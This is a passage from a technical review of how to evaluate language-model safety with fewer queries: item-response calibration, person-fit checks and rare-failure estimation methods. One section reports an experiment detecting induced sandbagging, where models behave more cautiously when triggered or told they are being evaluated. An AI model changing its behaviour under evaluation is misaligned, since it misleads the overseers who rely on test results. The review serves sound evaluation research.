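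Changing an agent's scaffold, the software that gives the language model tools and manages its steps, can also change how the agent behaves. In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Ndzomga found that subsets of agent tasks still ranked agents well after such a change but no longer gave accurate scores. An auditor checking a harm rate against a limit would then need a new calibration, even if the rankings still looked right.

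### How stable are the item parameters?

Estimates of item parameters can be unreliable even before an unusual model appears. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of models in half and found that the AdvBench prompts that discriminated best between models in one half kept 28% of their discrimination in the other, or 68% when the estimates used prior assumptions. On HarmBench, the figures were 38% and 76%.

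The losses are large because the program picks the prompts that did best in one group of models, and some of them did well by luck. If every safer model passes a prompt and every less safe one fails it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows indefinitely unless a prior limits it. Such perfect splits are more likely to occur by chance when there are few models.

A prompt's maximum information depends on the square of its discrimination, so a prompt that keeps 68% of its discrimination keeps about 46% of its maximum information, and one that keeps 28% keeps about 8%. A calibration on all 192 models should be more stable than one on half of them. But both halves came from the same pool of models, so comparing them measures only chance variation. A new kind of model could change the estimates further.

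According to *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that 30 models are too few to recover item parameters well. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models for two of their benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that needs no new responses. The evaluator treats the fitted parameters as true, uses them to simulate responses from the same number of models, and fits the parameters again. If the second set differs greatly from the first, the original estimates are unreliable. The check can show that there is too little data, but it can't show that the next model will behave differently, because every simulated model follows the fitted pattern.

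Difficulty seems to be more stable than discrimination. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted difficulties to 12 models on each of several benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and programming. It then refitted them with one model left out at a time, and the difficulties changed little. This is a milder test than splitting the models in half, because each new fit uses 11 of the original 12 models.

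*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also suggests that discrimination is the less reliable parameter. It compared accuracy on the most informative half of the questions in a multilingual version of MMLU with accuracy on the whole set. For models left out of the fitting, subsets chosen with the two-parameter model overstated accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Adding a third parameter for guessing raised the error to about 18 points. Subsets chosen with a one-parameter model, which gives every question the same discrimination, worked as well on the left-out models as on those used in the fitting. Neither safety study uses the raw pass rate on selected prompts as the full score, so this bias doesn't apply to them directly.

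The evidence from HarmBench is more favourable. OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar ability differed on only 13 of its 398 prompts, and Stewart and colleagues found no such differences between closed and open models, even though closed models are much safer on average. Most item parameters therefore seem to apply across these groups. But the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic included only 21 and 11 models respectively, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

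### Flagging unusual response patterns

Item response theory may still be useful when a model doesn't follow the usual pattern, because it can show that the pattern is unusual. A person-fit statistic, which educational testers developed to detect cheating and careless answers, measures how well a set of responses matches the predictions for a test-taker of that ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use one called l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the responses,

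l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and P is the predicted chance of a safe response. Subtracting the value expected at that ability and dividing by the standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the responses are surprising.

Suppose a model is tested on an easy prompt with P = 0.95 and a hard one with P = 0.3. Its pass rate is 50% whether it passes only the easy prompt or only the hard one, but l_z is 0.5 in the first case and −4.5 in the second.

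The researchers tested this on sandbagging, which here means that a model changes its behaviour because it recognizes an evaluation. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every prompt, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. Each test used 196 HarmBench prompts. The researchers set the cutoff for l_z at −0.87, which flags 10% of 171 ordinary models.

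| Where the model became more cautious | Typical change in estimated ability | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | +0.24 to +0.35 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only after a trigger phrase | +0.24 to +0.35 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every prompt | +1.69 | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The changes confined to a category or trigger barely affected estimated ability, but person-fit flagged 80% to 100% of them, depending on the wording of the instruction. Person-fit usually missed uniform caution because it looks more like the behaviour of an ordinary, safer model. Comparing the model's estimated ability with its earlier ability caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Using both checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of all three kinds.

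These results are good evidence that a category-specific change can stand out even when the overall score hardly moves. But the samples are small. The 80% figure comes from eight of ten runs, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 44% to 97%. A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for routine use. If five in every 100 models had changed and the check caught 90% of them, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

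The models in this experiment also became more cautious instead of failing in new ways. A new failure on an easy prompt should be easier to flag than added caution, if the test includes that prompt. Failing a prompt with P = 0.99 adds −4.6 to the log-likelihood, while passing one with P = 0.3 adds only −1.2. But if the researchers have discarded a prompt that every earlier model passed, it has no fitted P, so a failure on it can't affect l_z.

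A short adaptive test is also poorly suited to person-fit, because it favours prompts with uncertain outcomes. When P is exactly 0.5, a safe response and an unsafe one both add ln 0.5 to the log-likelihood, so neither is more surprising than the other, and a test made up entirely of such prompts would give person-fit no useful information. With 100 HarmBench prompts, person-fit flagged all 11 runs in which models changed only in their weakest category and received the plainest instruction, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not try it with ten prompts.

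They also compared models' responses prompt by prompt with stored results. One model available online had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items in two months, compared with the 2.0% normally expected from repeated runs. This comparison doesn't depend on fitted difficulties, so an evaluator could use it on prompts that every earlier model passed. In the example, comparing the fine-tuned model's responses to 100 random prompts with the results from before fine-tuning would reveal about three new failures on average.

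### Keeping some prompts random

An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing unfamiliar failures by drawing some of the test prompts at random. In the example, the evaluator could choose 70 prompts for how informative they are and draw the other 30 from the whole benchmark, including the prompts that the method would discard. Those 30 random prompts would have a 40% chance of missing all 30 new failures. If the failures persisted across five checkpoints and the evaluator drew a new random set for each, the chance of missing them at all five would be about 1%.

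The reserve works better if it covers the prompts that the selection method neglects. Drawing all 30 from the 300 unanimous prompts cuts the chance that a single test misses the failure from 40% to about 4%. If none of the 30 produces a failure, up to 27 of the 300 could still do so, at 95% confidence.

This protection reduces precision only slightly. Cutting the informative part of the test from 100 prompts to 70 increases the standard error of the ability estimate by at most about 20%, and by less if the evaluator drops the least informative prompts.

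Random prompts can also support a score estimate that uses earlier results without depending on them completely. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which predicts the new model's result on every item and then corrects for an unlucky draw:

estimate = average on the random items + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the items not run − average prediction for the items run)

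Suppose a model responds safely to 97 of 100 random prompts from a benchmark of 1,000. The average predicted safety score is 98.5% for those 100 and 99% for the other 900, which suggests that the sampled prompts were slightly harder than the rest. The estimate for the full benchmark is therefore 97% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 97.45%. Even if the predictions are poor, the model's observed failures still count in full.

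With stronger new models, AIPW was the only method that beat the plain random average overall. With 50 items, its average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the random average, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, the advantage nearly disappeared. Running 100 random items instead of 50 reduced the error more than AIPW did, to 3.1 points. On familiar kinds of models, 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, while the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50. These averages don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that doubling the random sample beats every other method even on familiar kinds of models.

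AIPW improves the estimate of the overall score, but it doesn't help find failures, because its random sample is no more likely to contain them than any other random sample of the same size.

### Refreshing the calibration

The other remedy is to run the full benchmark on some newer models and choose the prompts again. If the fine-tuned model joins the 40 earlier ones, each of the 30 fraud prompts has one failure among 41 results. The results are no longer unanimous, so the prompts stay in the pool. With enough anchor points, they could form their own cluster, and its anchor would help reveal the same failure in a later model. An adaptive test would probably still avoid these prompts, because 98% of models pass them.

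The full run finds the 30 failures, and refreshing the calibration only helps with later models, so evaluators still have to search for new failures. They must choose which models get a full run without knowing which ones have new failures. A change of training method or an unusual person-fit result would be a good reason for a full run, but models that raise no suspicion also need one occasionally.

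The choice of earlier models also matters. Vivek and colleagues found that anchor points predicted some outlying models poorly, and they recommend using a diverse set of earlier models. A larger set also helps, though perhaps less than expected. When Liu and colleagues halved their set of earlier models, the share of weakest groups found fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, while the error in the overall score rose by 20% to 26%. Evaluators might therefore be able to drop some outdated models without losing much information about weak areas. Ling and colleagues recommend checking shortened benchmark suites on models not used to build them, and running any unreliable part in full.

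A new calibration also shifts the ability scale, because the usual fit sets the models' average ability to zero. Adding many safer models therefore lowers the estimated ability of a model whose responses have not changed. To compare a model with its earlier version, the evaluator has to re-estimate both abilities on the new scale from stored responses.

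## Can rare failures be measured with fewer queries?

Rare failures can be measured with fewer queries, but mainly if the evaluator can already describe the failure. The subsets in earlier sections are designed to reproduce a benchmark's scores or rankings. Other methods deliberately sample where a particular failure is common, then correct for the resulting bias. They can estimate failure rates of one in 10,000 or lower with a small fraction of the samples that ordinary testing needs, though most require access to more than the model's answers.

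### Rare responses to a single prompt

Many benchmarks record one response per prompt at temperature zero. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and helps once, the recorded response will almost certainly be a refusal. But a million users who sent the same request at an ordinary temperature would get about 100 harmful responses.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much an evaluation misses when it samples only one response per request. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, running each request once at temperature zero and 10,000 times at temperature one.

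| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one harmful response, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge flags plain refusals less often than that, but it may make more mistakes on other models' more varied responses.

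### Importance sampling

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt one time in 10,000. A million responses sampled in the ordinary way would contain about 100 harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 10, so they would give the rate to within about 10%.

Importance sampling needs fewer responses because it draws them from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The original model's failure rate is

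Σ P(x)h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's responses, so the evaluator can estimate it from n of them:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x)h(x), with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

Each harmful response adds its weight, w, to the count instead of 1. Suppose the proposal fails 10% of the time and is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce any given harmful response, so each harmful response has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 900 responses then contains about 90 harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 9, and the estimated failure rate is 90 × 0.001/900, or one in 10,000. This estimate has a relative standard error of 10%, about the same as an estimate from a million responses sampled from the original model.

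A perfect proposal would generate only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so one sample would be enough to measure it. But building this proposal would require already knowing that rate.

False alarms from the judge can badly distort the estimate. The proposal generates safe responses slightly less often than the original model does, so their average weight is about 1.1, over a thousand times that of a harmful response. A single false alarm among the 900 responses would add about 12 in 10,000 to the estimate, 12 times the true rate. A person can check for false alarms by reading all of the roughly 90 flagged responses.

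### Uneven weights and missing failures

The saving is much smaller if the proposal favours some kinds of failure over others. Suppose half of the original model's harmful responses are plain instructions and half are stories that contain the instructions. The proposal still fails 10% of the time, but it writes plain instructions 9.9% of the time and stories only 0.1% of the time. The weights are now about 0.0005 for plain instructions and 0.05 for stories. Estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 25,000 samples instead of 900.

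| Harmful stories in 900 samples | Chance | Typical estimate (true rate: 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| One | 37% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 16% | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| Three or more | 6% | 2.2 in 10,000 or higher |

When the sample contains no stories, the estimate is half the true rate, yet it looks precise because all the observed weights are equal. If the proposal never produces stories, the estimate stays at half the true rate no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

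A common safeguard is to draw some of the samples from the original model, so that every response it could write has some chance of appearing. This prevents extremely large weights, but it rarely finds the missing failures. For example, 100 samples from the original model have only a 0.5% chance of including a harmful story.

Long responses make the problem worse because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its words (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). If the original model is 5% more likely than the proposal to choose each of 100 words, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

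Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that importance sampling can badly misestimate rare failure rates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. For one task with a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, two versions of importance sampling gave estimates below 2% of the true rate, with 95% intervals that stayed below 3% of it. The proposal distribution had not produced any of the insecure programs that the original model wrote. On another task, a single heavily weighted failure made one estimate 11 times too high.

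The estimates were much more accurate when the proposal wrote the same insecure programs as the original model. For the seven rates where it reproduced at least 90% of the known failures, every importance-sampling estimate was within a factor of 1.6 of the true rate. But Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate this overlap only because they had also run the ordinary test, which takes many queries. An auditor who used importance sampling to avoid that test wouldn't know the overlap.

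### Harmful requests with 10 to 20 times fewer samples

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the StrongREJECT requests, drawing responses from altered versions of each model that respond harmfully more often. They could adjust how strongly to alter the model, how much to blend the altered version with the original, and how many words to generate before switching back to the original. Switching back keeps the importance weights more even, because the probability ratio for every later word is 1.

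They chose the settings by the cross-entropy method. In a pilot on 10% of the requests, they drew responses using many different settings, and scored each candidate proposal q by

Σ w(x)h(x) log q(x)

where w(x) corrects for the way the pilot drew each response. The highest score goes to the proposal that gives the weighted harmful responses the highest average log-probability. A proposal that almost never writes harmful stories gets a low score if the pilot contains such a story. If the pilot contains none, the score doesn't reveal the gap.

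The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of one in 10,000.

The evidence is weaker for rates around one in 10,000 than for rates around one in 1,000. If a request's true rate is one in 10,000, an ordinary run of 10,000 responses contains no harmful ones 37% of the time, and the researchers left requests with no harmful responses out of the comparison. For the remaining requests, the ordinary estimate would average 1.6 in 10,000 rather than 1, so it is a poor reference.

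They also found that the rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request, and some raised the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. One paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability from about one in 8 million to 28%. The lower figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, but the paraphrase clearly made a rare failure common.

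The method needs some harmful responses to start with. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the proposal with a signal that shows how close it is to producing a specified event. They tested their version on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events in one test set with probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. However, the models were small, and many of the events were simple and verifiable, such as the presence of particular words. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million.

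### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Another approach measures the failure rate in less safe versions of the model and extends the trend to the original. In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the word choices of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend increased. If the rate is 10% at a 40% share and 1% at a 60% share, the line predicts 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% at 100%, which is the original model.

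Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench prompts on which the model never failed in 100 tries and asked which ones would produce a failure in 100,000. Their method sorted the prompts as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, but that saving is for sorting, not for measuring exact rates. The method also beat importance sampling, though for that comparison they used the less safe version of the model directly as the proposal, without tuning it as Angell and colleagues did.

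Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from a single blend. They know the probability of each failing response under both models, so they can calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the blend. An error in this slope matters more the further they extrapolate. In the example above, measuring only at the 40% share and getting a slope that is 10% too shallow would double the estimated rate.

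In tests on code, 37 of 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. On the task where importance sampling gave less than 2% of the true rate, extrapolation was only 31% too high. Its worst estimates were five times too high and about eight times too low. Accuracy within a factor of three is enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but not to show that a new version has halved the rate.

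### Copying promising responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model, not an altered one. A program starts many responses and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies those that look likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, then adjusts how much each remaining response counts in the estimate to compensate.

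Suppose the program pauses 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to end harmfully. It replaces those two with 50 copies, which split their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It reduces the other 98 to 50, which split the remaining 0.98. Each of the resulting 100 then continues differently. If five copies of the first two responses end harmfully and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

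The estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the responses, but poor sorting makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues sort them by the model's internal activity, which can indicate early whether a response will be harmful. If the evaluator later changes the definition of harm, the saved responses still give an estimate that is correct on average, because the original model wrote all of them.

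### Searching for the prompts that fail

Importance sampling also works on prompts. Kim and colleagues, whose study of school mathematics problems appeared earlier, used it to find which names and numbers made a model fail. They applied the cross-entropy method in rounds:

1. Generate versions of a problem with every value equally likely.
2. Run the model and keep the versions that it fails.
3. Weight those failures to correct for uneven sampling, and make the values that appear in them more likely.
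4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new versions, for ten rounds in all.
5. Mix in some evenly drawn versions and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

For example, if the fraction 2/7 appears in 5% of versions at first and in 50% after the last round, each failure on a version with that fraction gets a weight of 0.1, other things being equal.

The largest reduction in queries was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem when the researchers took a majority vote of 16 answers. With a vote of four answers, the same model needed almost as many queries as before on that problem. No other pair of model and problem had more than about a 17-fold reduction, and many had less than a twofold one. The researchers picked the best sample sizes after seeing the results, so an evaluator who had to choose in advance would probably save fewer queries.

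The method can't learn anything until it finds a failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 500 versions would contain no failures 95% of the time, and the sampling would remain random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with importance sampling over inputs. For the rarest behaviours, it often finds no prompt that triggers the behaviour, so the estimate is zero.

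A severity score can guide a search towards a failure before any prompt has triggered it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called RareTrap to look for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive responses. RareTrap keeps the prompts with the longest responses, searches for similar prompts, and raises the required length step by step. If 10% of prompts pass the first length, and 10% of those that pass each length also pass the next, the probability of passing the third length is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

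RareTrap can work with as few as 200 responses and needs no access to the model beyond its answers. But a judge that labels responses only as safe or unsafe gives RareTrap no intermediate steps to follow. RareTrap's probabilities apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as failure rates in real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses the problem of unrealistic prompts by simulating how people use a model. Its rate estimates were better than those from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. However, Eshra and colleagues point out that direct sampling of this kind is imprecise when failures are very rare.

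### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be. For every query in a small test, they measure the probability p of a particular harmful response. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. Under this formula, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. The formula then predicts a chance of about one in 15,000 for the worst query in 10,000, and about one in 3,000 for the worst in 100,000.

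Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which the researchers could read directly from the model. Many differently worded answers would be just as harmful, so the true risk is higher than that probability. The forecasts were also fairly accurate in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled whole responses.

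Forecasts of this kind assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to predict risk on unseen queries, but they split the paraphrases at random into test and unseen sets, so nearly every unseen query was a paraphrase of a test query. The accuracy of their predictions is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work on new kinds of request. The assumption would also fail if attackers adapted to the model's refusals.

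### Choosing which clean prompts to repeat

Active testing uses early results to decide what to run next. It is usually used to estimate an average accurately, as in Liu and colleagues' approximate Neyman allocation. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) instead uses it to find rare failures.

Researchers collected five responses to each of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts, and later another 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall harm rate but far too few to find the failing prompts.

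The researchers then used only the first five responses to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. Repeating the 10% with the highest predicted risk found 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random choice. A simple rule, repeating the clean prompts most similar to ones that had already failed, found 24% for Qwen.

Broadwater and Broadwater did not compare sampling 150 extra responses for each of a tenth of the clean prompts with sampling 15 for every clean prompt, which takes the same total number of responses. The even spread might find just as many failures, because prompts that fail fairly often would fail at least once in 15 tries.

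Some of the hidden failures may also be labelling errors. The judge agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 responses. If it flagged 0.1% of safe responses, then in 150 tries per prompt it would flag at least one response for 14% of prompts whose responses were all safe.

### Known and unknown failures

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how far they can cover failures the evaluator has not anticipated.

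| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with an altered model | The altered model produces all the main forms of the failure | Model weights and word probabilities | The rate of a defined failure on chosen prompts |
| Extrapolation from a less safe version | The trend continues to the original model | Word probabilities from both versions | The rate of a defined failure on chosen prompts |
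| Copying promising responses | Unfinished responses show signs of the failure | Control over generation and the model's internal activity | The rate of a defined failure on chosen prompts |
| Cross-entropy search over templates | Failures cluster on a few values | Answers only | Unexpected values that cause failures within a template |
| RareTrap | Severity increases in measurable steps | Answers only | New prompts that produce a behaviour with a severity score |
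| Forecasting | Later queries resemble the test queries | Response probabilities or repeated answers | How large a named risk may become |
| Repeating high-risk clean prompts | Prompts that fail resemble one another | Answers only | More failing prompts, mostly similar to known ones |

None of these methods is designed to find an unknown category of harm. Repeating the clean prompts that resemble earlier failures steers the search away from categories where nothing has failed yet. The initial five responses to every prompt are more useful for finding them.

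These methods also save responses only compared with repeating each prompt thousands of times. With 500 samples per prompt, importance sampling on all of AIR-Bench would take about 2.8 million responses, compared with 5,694 for an ordinary run. It would be feasible for a few prompts where even a very rare failure would be serious.

Repeating prompts doesn't help find failures like model B's, which occur every time the prompt is run. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 35% chance of missing all ten failing prompts, even if each sampled prompt is run 500 times. Running all 1,000 prompts once finds all ten, with 1,000 responses instead of 50,000.
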